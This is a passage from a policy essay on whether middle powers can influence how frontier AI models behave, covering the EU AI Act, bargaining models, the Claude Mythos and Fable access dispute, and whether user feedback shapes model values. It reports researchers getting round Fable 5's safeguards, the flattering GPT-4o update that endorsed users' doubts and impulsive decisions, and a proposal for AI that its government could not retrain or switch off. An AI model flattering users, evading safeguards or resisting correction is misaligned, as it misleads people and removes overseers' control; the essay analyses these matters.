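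The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies, because 13% of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI and 53% of those cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, or roughly 3% of the sample. Many of them may be legally required to comply, because an American company that sells an AI product in Europe has to obey the Act there. The foundation itself describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

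Citing the Act is also weak evidence that any model behaves differently. Most companies in a sample this broad buy AI from someone else, and a bank can add a paragraph about the Act to its annual report without changing the model it uses. Even checks on how companies use AI are rare, with only 12.4% requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Better evidence would compare a model's answers before and after a rule took effect, inside and outside the EU. Under earlier digital laws, some American companies changed only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article on the same data in The Brussels Times.

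### Refusing the choice between speed and caution

Some European researchers think a country can regulate AI firmly and still use a great deal of it. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, advises Europe to enforce its rules well and adopt the best AI available, wherever it comes from. Bruegel argues that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it follows, since a European company could also build biased models. It expects any lead at the frontier to be short-lived because rivals catch up quickly, so it recommends that Europe spend less on competing there and more on fitting AI into its industries, using open models where possible.

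This would preserve the use and revenue that slow adopters lose. It also relies on the law to keep foreign models in line with European values. Bruegel says the Act provides tools against bias introduced during development, but for general-purpose models those tools are mostly documentation and risk management, so a political slant could easily remain.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, objects to speed as a goal in itself. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, accept that governments must keep up with AI to have any stake in its future. But they think Britain and the EU have put far more effort into growing their AI industries than into deciding what AI should do. They call the missing policy "directionism". Under this policy, a health ministry might pay for reductions in hospital admissions instead of buying software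 licences. A government might also require independent audits of high-risk products, which would create a market for auditing companies.

Most of these measures would shape the products built on models rather than the models themselves. Powell and Jung's proposals on market power would affect developers more directly. They want European competition authorities to act together against the largest technology companies, and they argue that these companies could not then credibly threaten to leave, because the combined market is too big to abandon. The GovAI figures are consistent with that so far, since none of the four developers has left. But a company can also put pressure on Europe by withholding individual products, and Meta has delayed or withheld about a quarter of its model releases there while staying in the market.

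## The case that influence belongs to suppliers, and that heavy use brings dependence

Meta can keep a model out of Europe because Meta owns it. Some people conclude that influence over a model's behaviour belongs to whoever owns the model, controls the chips it runs on, or governs the country where the developer is based. On this view, any other country is only a customer, and one that uses a great deal of AI may become too dependent on its supplier to leave.

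Few countries have these assets. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Yet it ranks only 21st in the world for AI use.

### Hirschman on trade and power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how one country can gain power over another through trade, as Germany had over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. He argued that any country can threaten to stop trading, but the threat is strongest when the other side would lose more. By 1938 Bulgaria did over half its trade with Germany, which did only a percent or two of its trade with Bulgaria, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

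This power comes from the benefits of trade, so the more Bulgaria gained by selling to Germany, the more it stood to lose if that trade stopped. Hirschman also considered how long a country would need to find other partners, and how hard the people who profited from the trade would lobby to keep the stronger partner happy. A health service that runs its appointments through one company's AI is in a similar position. It benefits from the system and would need months to replace it, and its managers would probably oppose any quarrel with the supplier.

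Hirschman later thought he had overlooked how dependent countries respond. In a 1978 essay, he argued that a dependent country has more reason than its partner to think about the relationship, so it may work harder to escape than the stronger country works to keep it dependent.

### When a threat to ban a system works

Suppose a government tells a developer to change how its system behaves or leave the country. Four quantities, each measured per year, determine whether the threat works:

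- *R* is what the developer loses if the country shuts it out.
- *C* is what the developer pays to comply.
- *L* is what the country loses without the system.
- *H* is the harm the country suffers if the system runs unchanged.

The developer would rather comply than leave if *R* is greater than *C*. But it also has to believe the threat, and the government would gain from carrying out a permanent ban only if *H* is greater than *L*. So the threat works if

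*R* > *C* and *H* > *L*

Adoption raises both *R* and *L*, so it makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The table uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars a year, with *C* = 0.5 and *H* = 3.

| Use of the system | *R* | *L* | Would the developer rather comply than leave? | Would the government carry out the ban? | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
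| Middling | 0.9 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy | 1.8 | 6 | Yes | No | No |

Only the country with moderate use can influence the developer by threatening to ban the system. The country with low use could easily do without the system, but the developer would lose little if it did. The country with heavy use is a valuable customer, but the developer knows that a ban would harm that country twice as much as the problem it wants to stop.

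This result depends on holding *H* fixed. If the harm comes from the system's answers to users, it should grow as more people use the system. If *H* tripled along with *L* between the middling and heavy cases, it would reach 9, and the heavy user would again be willing to impose a ban. So heavy use weakens the threat of a ban only if dependence grows faster than harm. Dependence might well grow faster, because offices that rely on a system for years tend to lose the staff and habits they would need to manage without it.

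Whether the country has other suppliers matters even more. If the heavy user could switch to a rival system that was nearly as good, it would lose only the cost of switching and the difference in quality, perhaps 1 instead of 6. A country can therefore use a lot of AI without depending much on any one developer. But if all the good alternatives are American, switching does little to protect it from a decision by the US government.

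### Fines and short suspensions

A government too dependent on a system to ban it may still be able to fine the developer. In the heavy-use case, complying would cost the developer 0.5 and leaving would cost it 1.8, so a fine of 1 would make compliance its cheapest option. The country would keep the system throughout. The fine wouldn't help the country with low use, because the developer would leave and lose 0.3 rather than comply or pay the fine.

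Short suspensions can also work, though less comfortably. In one month without the system, the heavy user would lose 0.5 and the developer 0.15. The developer would not spend 0.5 a year on compliance to avoid a loss of 0.15, unless it expected more suspensions to follow. If it expected four such months a year, it would lose 0.6 and do better to comply. Over those four months, the heavy user would lose 2 in use but avoid 1 in harm. Its government might sensibly accept that net loss of 1 once to end a harm of 3 a year, but it would not want to accept it every year.

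These calculations leave out the developer's home government, which may retaliate. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that the Trump administration combines its sources of leverage, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence when trade talks stall. Even a fine that costs nothing to collect could harm the country imposing it if it also put a defence agreement at risk.

### How much one country's custom weighs

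Anthropic's IPO documents allow a rough estimate of *R*. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. A country that accounted for a tenth of that third would be a large foreign customer, and if it banned Claude, Anthropic would lose about 3.3% of its revenue.

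Anthropic has been growing fast enough to make up a 3.3% loss of revenue in little more than a week. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that cites the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. If a third of revenue still comes from abroad, foreign customers together paid about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, only slightly more than the $5.4 billion increase in total revenue from the previous quarter.

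For now, Anthropic is unlikely to worry much if a single middle power threatens to stop paying. Anthropic can't keep growing at its current rate for long, though, and one country's business will matter more when growth slows. A developer with a different mix of customers might also care more about a particular market, as OpenAI presumably does about India.

A shortage of computing power would weaken the threat further. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, so a seller that loses a market loses the revenue and saves almost nothing. A frontier model needs scarce chips for every answer, and the developer can use those chips to serve other customers. If the middling country in the table pays 0.9 but the developer could sell the same computing power elsewhere for 0.7, being shut out costs the developer only 0.2, less than the 0.5 it would pay to comply. Leicht concludes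 that market power still exists under these conditions but that the shortage has "strongly diminished" it.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In 2026 there was a struggle over access to a frontier model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic feared that such a model could make large cyberattacks more likely, according to Nolan (2026), and released it only to selected organisations for defensive use. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. Leicht describes companies in allied capitals scrolling down the page looking for a non-American partner. OpenAI then similarly restricted its own cybersecurity model.

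Other countries could ask for access but had no way to insist on it. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, pointed out that foreign institutions couldn't compel a private American company to supply what their regulators thought their financial systems needed.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to the model from roughly 50 organisations to about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It had worked on the expansion for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

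A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the general public. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with the US government and private testers.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

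Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. According to a Wired report that Tom Reed mentioned in an interview with Leicht for 80,000 Hours, another reason was that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials alleged had ties to China.

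The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

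The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and that a newer version, Mythos 5.1, was still closed.

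### Adoption, regulation or alliance?

Adoption explains little about who got access. People in Ireland, France and Spain use AI more than Americans do, but the EU's agency waited months for a model that American companies had from the start. South Korea's use had grown faster than any other country's, yet if Wired was right, supplying a Korean company counted against Anthropic in Washington.

The EU's strict law did not bring quick access either. ENISA received Mythos 5 about a month after the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect, so those powers may have helped. But ENISA is testing how well the model finds vulnerabilities, not inspecting it for compliance with the Act.

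Alliance with the United States is a somewhat better explanation. British testers worked on Fable before its release, and the 150 organisations joined after talks that included the US government. But technical skill may explain Britain's role equally well, since the country had built an institute that could do the testing. The order of 12 June also treated British and Russian citizens the same way.

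American jurisdiction explains the record best, because nothing else explains how one order could switch the models off everywhere. The first named partners were also American, as were the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back. That pattern may partly reflect the fact that American companies make much of the software the rest of the world relies on, so any effort to protect it would probably begin with them.

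Access to a model also differs from influence over its behaviour. ENISA can test Mythos for years without Anthropic changing anything. The US order led within three weeks to a safeguard that applied to Fable's users everywhere, and the government obtained it without using its power as a customer. A programmer in Brazil had more harmless requests blocked because of a decision in which Brazil had no part. However, such an order is unusually easy to justify when the subject is hacking, and Washington would find it much harder to invoke national security to dictate what Claude says about Kashmir.

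The Americans also had something to lose. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a release to earn high profits before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. He adds that American companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to almost the whole world. Foreign customers therefore have considerable collective bargaining power, but they would have to act together to use it.

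### Better terms for importers

Leicht has proposed two quite different responses. The more modest is for middle powers to import frontier AI on terms that make it harder for suppliers to exploit them. Leicht sees three dangers in relying on foreign AI. A supplier might gradually raise its prices or offer a weaker product. It might ration access when computing power is short, much as oil exporters restrict supply. Or it might cut a country off completely.

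Leicht recommends different defences against high prices, rationing and a complete cut-off. Being able to change suppliers protects a country from high prices. Buying from data centres in several places makes rationing less harmful, since countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil. A government can prepare for a complete cut-off by running its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home and keeping a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback, even though Mistral's models are weaker. Leicht also thinks national governments should negotiate framework agreements with developers that cover both public bodies and private firms, because ordinary subscriptions let the supplier change its terms too easily.

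In the bargaining model, a fallback lowers *L*. If Mistral's models could replace enough of an American system to cut the heavy user's loss from 6 to 2.5, the country would again lose less from a ban than from the harm of 3, and the developer would have to take the threat of a ban seriously.

Leicht also proposes that countries offer developers data centres in return for access. If a country can get a large one running within about two years, he thinks a developer might promise that country's firms the same models that American firms can buy. If the developer broke the promise, the country could cut off the data centre's power. The developer would therefore have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on that country. This raises *R* in a way that chatbot subscriptions do not, because the data centre supplies computing power, which developers are short of.

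Reed objected in the interview that a developer could do nothing if its government ordered it to stop. Leicht replied that such a promise mainly guards against commercial discrimination, in which a model is sold only in America. He thought access to restricted models such as Mythos would depend mostly on shared security standards, including limits on a company's ties to China. Chatham House describes a more extreme scenario in which countries commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access. They would then have little left to bargain with if they disliked how the models behaved.

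### A $500 billion alternative

The Fable shutdown prompted Leicht's more ambitious proposal. Washington had cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them, so indifference that might once have given small countries room to escape had instead harmed them. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if the best models prove decisive and the United States remains this unpredictable, a country can be secure only with its own frontier model. He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

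No middle power could pay for this alone. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join when they were ready. Governments would provide most of the money and own much of the resulting company, but its managers would run it like an existing frontier developer. The project would spend more than half its budget, $275–300 billion, on about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, and about $25 billion more on buying the useful parts of existing AI companies. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the project, and members would commit most of their resources in advance so that they couldn't easily withdraw.

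The sum, $125 billion a year, is large, but these countries could afford it. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings, but Leicht warns against comparing the two figures directly because those companies must also provide services to billions of people. He worries more about politics. Washington could offer one member, perhaps Britain, new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, and he doubts that any treasury would currently agree to pay its share.

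Leicht says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praised the essay but warned that it could inadvertently become an argument for doing nothing.

The project would give its members direct control over one frontier system. They could write its behaviour specification and choose its training data, if they could agree with each other. They would gain influence over how Claude or ChatGPT behaves only if the project became a strong enough rival to make American developers more anxious to please foreign customers. The members would not need to have adopted AI quickly, but they would need to start building very soon.

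### Asking for a model that refuses

Forethought's plan for middle powers, written by Tom Davidson and also available as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, assumes that these countries will not build frontier models. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and fears that the United States could then dominate every other country.

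In the first stage of the plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, above all by securing access to frontier AI. Adoption helps secure that access, because the more they use American systems, the more revenue American companies would lose by cutting them off. Davidson would also have middle powers host data centres, support American foreign policy and invest in the developers in return for guaranteed access.

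If Hirschman was right, adoption is the weakest of these levers, because greater use raises what the customer would lose if the relationship ended, as well as what the seller would lose. Investment may not buy much control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a trust that can elect most of the board and a founder-owned company with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. A government that bought billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares would still have to negotiate any promise of access separately.

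The strongest threats Davidson describes do not depend on middle powers being customers. If the United States refused them access, they could turn to China and offer it the chips and chip-making equipment that the United States needs. Later they might demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the United States broke its side of the bargain. Davidson acknowledges that the threat over chips is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

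In the second stage, middle powers would use their remaining leverage to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush them. Davidson thinks the United States might accept this, because it could still grow rich and protect itself, and would avoid a conflict with its allies. The refusal would have to apply to the system that the American government itself used, so no country could secure it through a local change.

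The United States would also have to be unable to remove the refusal later. If it could retrain the model, replace it with a stronger one or switch it off, other countries would have only its promise not to. To make the commitment binding, the United States would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Davidson admits could seem "insane" to Americans. Other governments would struggle to check that it had done so. They could inspect a training run, but they would also have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the one meant to protect them.

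Davidson recommends that middle powers start with smaller demands, because he expects their leverage to shrink as the American lead grows. They could ask to see the behaviour specifications of powerful models that the US government uses, and press for military AI to obey international law.

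## Whether feedback and data from a country's users change a model's values

A country's people might influence AI models by using them, if developers train on what users type and how they rate the answers. The argument that slow adopters lose influence depends on developers doing this, and on the data reflecting users' values as well as their complaints about errors.

### From one click to the model's weights

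If a student in Mumbai asks ChatGPT who Kashmir belongs to, gets an even-handed answer and clicks thumbs-down, several things have to happen before that click affects anyone else.

First, OpenAI needs permission to use the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If the student has opted out but rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

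Next, the developer chooses which conversations to use and how. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers see a subset of chats, mark answers that are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The student therefore supplies only the question, while the answer comes from a reviewer trained by Google who may never have been to India. With more use in India, Google would learn what Indians ask about and where Gemini fails them, but not what Gemini should tell them about Kashmir.

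A rating can have a more direct effect, as OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In post-training, an answer's score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts, so the student's thumbs-down might count for little against a signal that rewards even-handedness.

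Users have another chance to influence the result just before release. OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of them and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use it. It uses these reactions to help decide whether to release the model, though by then the training is over.

### Whose conversations count

The main American developers all train on some consumer chats. Anthropic began asking its personal users for permission in 2025, with its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Microsoft explains its rules in an FAQ about its Copilot assistant.

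| Developer | Does it train on consumer chats? | What does it leave out? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Temporary chats, and business use unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Business, government and education plans, and use through other companies' software |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Temporary chats, unless the user sends feedback |
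| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | Work accounts, users under 18, anyone not signed in, and everyone in six countries |

These exclusions weaken the link between national adoption and training data. If Chile bought its AI tutor through Claude for Education, the pupils' chats would not be used to train Claude by default, however many accounts the ministry bought. The ministry could still complain to Anthropic, and its staff might explain the problem better than users could by clicking thumbs-down. But a country that adopts AI widely in its offices and schools may supply less training data than one where the government avoids AI and people use free chatbots at home.

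Early use could also have a lasting effect. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user lets it train on them, and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. A conversation from 2026 might therefore help train several generations of models.

EU users get similar treatment from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, allows training on consumer chats on the basis of "legitimate interests", a legal ground in the GDPR that does not require the user's consent. Fortune (2024) called it the vaguest ground available. Google relies on it too. Europeans have a legal right to object, but OpenAI also lets users elsewhere opt out, so the practical difference is small.

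In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), Microsoft said it would not train on consumer data from the European Economic Area until further notice. It now excludes only Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. Copilot can therefore be trained on chats from Germany but not from South Korea, despite South Korea's rapid adoption of AI. Microsoft says that more varied conversations help its models handle regional languages and cultural references, which implies that Koreans may get a slightly worse product. Microsoft does not suggest that they have less influence over the model's values.

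### The flattering update

The clearest case of user ratings changing a frontier model came in April 2025. OpenAI had made several changes at once to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

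OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. But the clicks may have been only part of the cause, since the update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats.

Users also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group who tried it liked it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a choice it later called wrong. It has since promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' reactions are favourable. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

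The episode shows that mass feedback can change a model for everyone. Even users who had never rated an answer got the flattering version. But the feedback had this effect because people in many countries like hearing that they are right. National values differ, so ratings that express them will partly cancel out when a developer pools them. OpenAI also disliked the result and reversed the change within days, and it could do the same if a model started to favour one country's view of Kashmir.

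### How much one country's share can do

Suppose raters choose between two answers, A and B. In one country 80% of raters prefer A, but only 40% do everywhere else. If the country supplies a share *s* of the ratings, the proportion preferring A is

0.8*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.4*s*

A gets a majority only if *s* is more than 25%. If the country triples its share from 2% to 6%, support for A rises from 40.8% to 42.4%, and B still wins.

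Hardly any country could supply a quarter of the ratings. Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 imply roughly 950 million AI users worldwide. Japan has just under 2% of them, and would have less than 4% if the Japanese used AI as much as the French do. Ireland would have about 0.4% if every working-age person there used AI. India comes closest to a quarter, with nearly a fifth. A single developer's users may be distributed differently across countries, but most middle powers would remain far below 25%.

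Training can leave a minority with even less than these totals suggest. In the classic method, the second model learns scores for A and B whose difference, *d*, is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. When 40.8% prefer A,

*d* = ln(0.408 / 0.592) = −0.37

and when 42.4% do, *d* is −0.31. The developer then trains the main model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If that model was at first equally likely to give either answer, training pushes its odds of giving A towards *e*^(*d*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β set at 0.1, the model ends up giving A about 2% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. Two-fifths of raters prefer A, but users almost never see it.

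A small country is more likely to change the outcome when other raters are almost evenly divided. If 49% of them preferred A, the country would need to supply only a little over 3% of the ratings, so raising its share from 2% to 6% would change the outcome.

A country's users also have more influence on subjects that mainly interest them. Indians probably ask about Kashmir much more often than Brazilians do, so they could supply most of the ratings on that subject while supplying a fifth of all ratings. Language has a similar effect, because a model can learn to respond differently in different languages. People in Japan provide most of the ratings of answers in Japanese, so Japan could have considerable influence over those answers even with 2% of the world's users. Austria would have much less influence over answers in German, because Germany has about nine times as many people.

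### When the answers on offer are all alike

Raters often don't see answer A, though the example assumes they do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report this finding in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, from the research behind the Community Alignment dataset. Most of these researchers work at Meta, which develops its own models.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the answers differed along one of two scales used to compare values around the world. One scale runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the other runs from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.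 Two answers reflected opposite ends of the scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the standard response of Meta's Llama 3.3.

People disagreed widely within every country, although the average was close to the middle. The models disagreed much less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the value being judged, but its mistakes seem unlikely to explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

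This uniformity limits what developers can learn from ratings. A religious person struggling with a loss might want an answer that draws on faith, but if every answer on offer is secular, they can only pick the best secular one. Even with a million more such ratings from a religious country, the developer would not learn whether users want answers that draw on faith. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that put security first.

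The researchers then tried to teach models these neglected preferences using PRISM, an Oxford-led collection of ratings from paid participants in many countries. Four common methods of steering or training a model all failed. The same methods did much better when the researchers asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Of these sets of answers, 60% included a traditional one and 53% included one about security. The researchers used this approach to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. A developer can give a model the same instruction at any time, but users can't make the developer do so by rating more answers.

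The survey also complicates the idea that a nation has one set of values. If Indians disagree among themselves about as much as people elsewhere do, a model trained to reflect the average Indian's values would still not reflect those of many Indians.

Zhang and colleagues found that in French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and that in Hindi some gave more traditional answers. This fits the idea that speakers of a language can influence answers in that language, though the Hindi difference may come from what people have written in Hindi rather than from how they rate chatbots.

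Measuring whether feedback has changed a model's values is difficult because its answers can vary with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking for the same judgements plainly or as part of a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a video script. The task often changed the answer. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model would trade for one in another, and the typical rate changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. A government might therefore find that ChatGPT had become more sympathetic to its position in survey answers but not in the news articles it wrote.

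### Supplying the data without the users

If developers lack well-designed data, a country might provide it without waiting for its people to adopt AI. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) shows how few people this can take. Its dataset contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers with ratings. Nine native speakers (two of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese) did most of the work. They rated answers from nine models for how well each suited the culture, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to train small open models.

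Google's Gemma 2 improved on all three cultures. On a ten-point scale, its average rose from 6.49 to 6.89 for China, from 5.33 to 5.84 for the Arab world and from 5.09 to 5.28 for Japan. CARE also worked better than general-purpose preference data 3 to 17 times larger. But a small Mistral model's score for Japan barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.35. Guo and colleagues found that models with little cultural knowledge initially gained little from the ratings, so a country poorly represented in the original training text may have to improve that representation first.

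Most of CARE's questions are about knowledge, such as manners, proverbs and everyday facts that locals take for granted. Only one of its five categories covers opinions. CARE shows that a few people can help a model understand Japan better, which is different from making it agree with the Japanese on a disputed question. Two raters can hardly represent the whole Arab world, even if other Arabic speakers would rate manners and proverbs much as they did.

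*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying values. It uses PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations on controversial subjects, to build separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. A reward model predicts which answer a person would pick. "Steerable" means a developer can choose which country's preferences to apply.

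Their method starts with a general reward model and drops the comparisons on which it already agrees with the country's raters. It then gives less weight to those on which it disagrees strongly. The weight of each comparison is

*w* = min(*e*^((*r*₊ − *r*₋)/β), 1)

where *r*₊ is the general model's score for the answer that the country's rater preferred, *r*₋ is its score for the other answer, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a comparison counts for 37% if the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher, and for 5% if it scores that answer three points higher.

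In one set of tests, the general model predicted the choices of raters in the seven countries 58.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training on each country's ratings raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. The improvement is small, but the new method needed only a third to a half of the comparisons.

The weighting works against a country that wants its distinctive values to count, because the more its raters differ from the general model, the less their choices affect training. On a separate set of tests meant to isolate what was distinctive about each country, the best version agreed with local raters only 28.7% of the time. A version trained on all the disagreements at full weight agreed 63.0% of the time, but did worse than guessing on the ordinary tests. Oh and colleagues consider the lower figure a reasonable trade-off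 for balance, because a strong disagreement may reflect a rater's mistake or an extreme view. A government might reply that it may also reflect the country's distinctive values.

A cautious country could probably produce useful preference data with a few hundred paid participants and some good researchers. The difficulty would be getting a developer to use the data. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, recommends that public institutions contribute data and that developers add local reward models to their existing training. But a reward model for Chile would most naturally produce a version of the model for Chile. If the developer mixed Chile's preferences into training for everyone, they would be diluted in the pool, as Chilean users' clicks are, unless the developer gave them extra weight.

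### Paid raters and public consultations

The people whose judgements train a model need not use it or live in a country where many people do. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Among those who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Bangladesh has a low rate of AI use, but Bangladeshi contractors may have had more direct influence over InstructGPT than millions of later users in France.

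This is not Bangladeshi influence, however, because a paid rater whose guidelines favour even-handed answers about Kashmir will reward them whatever she thinks of the dispute. Her own views matter mainly where the guidelines are vague. Raters may also matter less than before, since OpenAI now takes some of its examples of ideal answers from existing models.

Academic projects give raters more freedom, and some deliberately recruit from neglected countries. PRISM recruited people from 33 such countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). But the vast majority of preference datasets are in English. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises such projects because participants have no power over the resulting model.

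Developers have also consulted the public about the rules themselves. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Chile, India, Japan and Kenya, for *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

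Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 sensitive requests. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these differences into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed.

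OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some proposals clarified the Spec, while others would have altered its principles. OpenAI was less willing to change the highest-ranking rules, and its reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political persuasion. It did not check the final wording with the participants. It also concentrated on preferences shared across the whole group, so a view held mainly by the Japanese participants would have had little chance of being adopted.

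Any change to the Spec can affect users everywhere, so a few dozen people in Kenya had a very small part in a global change. Their influence did not depend on other people in their country using ChatGPT. OpenAI has since said it is investing in more consultations of this kind.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2023. It had roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained an experimental model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The paper also notes that the process amounted to majority rule, because the winning principles would govern the model even for people who voted against them. In a worldwide vote, Japan would again have about 1.5% of the voters. If OpenAI or Anthropic instead gave each country an equal voice, Japan would count for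 as much as India, however little people in Japan used AI.

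## What countries obtain through localization, and whether market share carries values abroad

A government that can't change a model for everyone may still be able to get a version adapted for its own people. OpenAI has published rules on how much it will change in such a version.

### What OpenAI will change for a country

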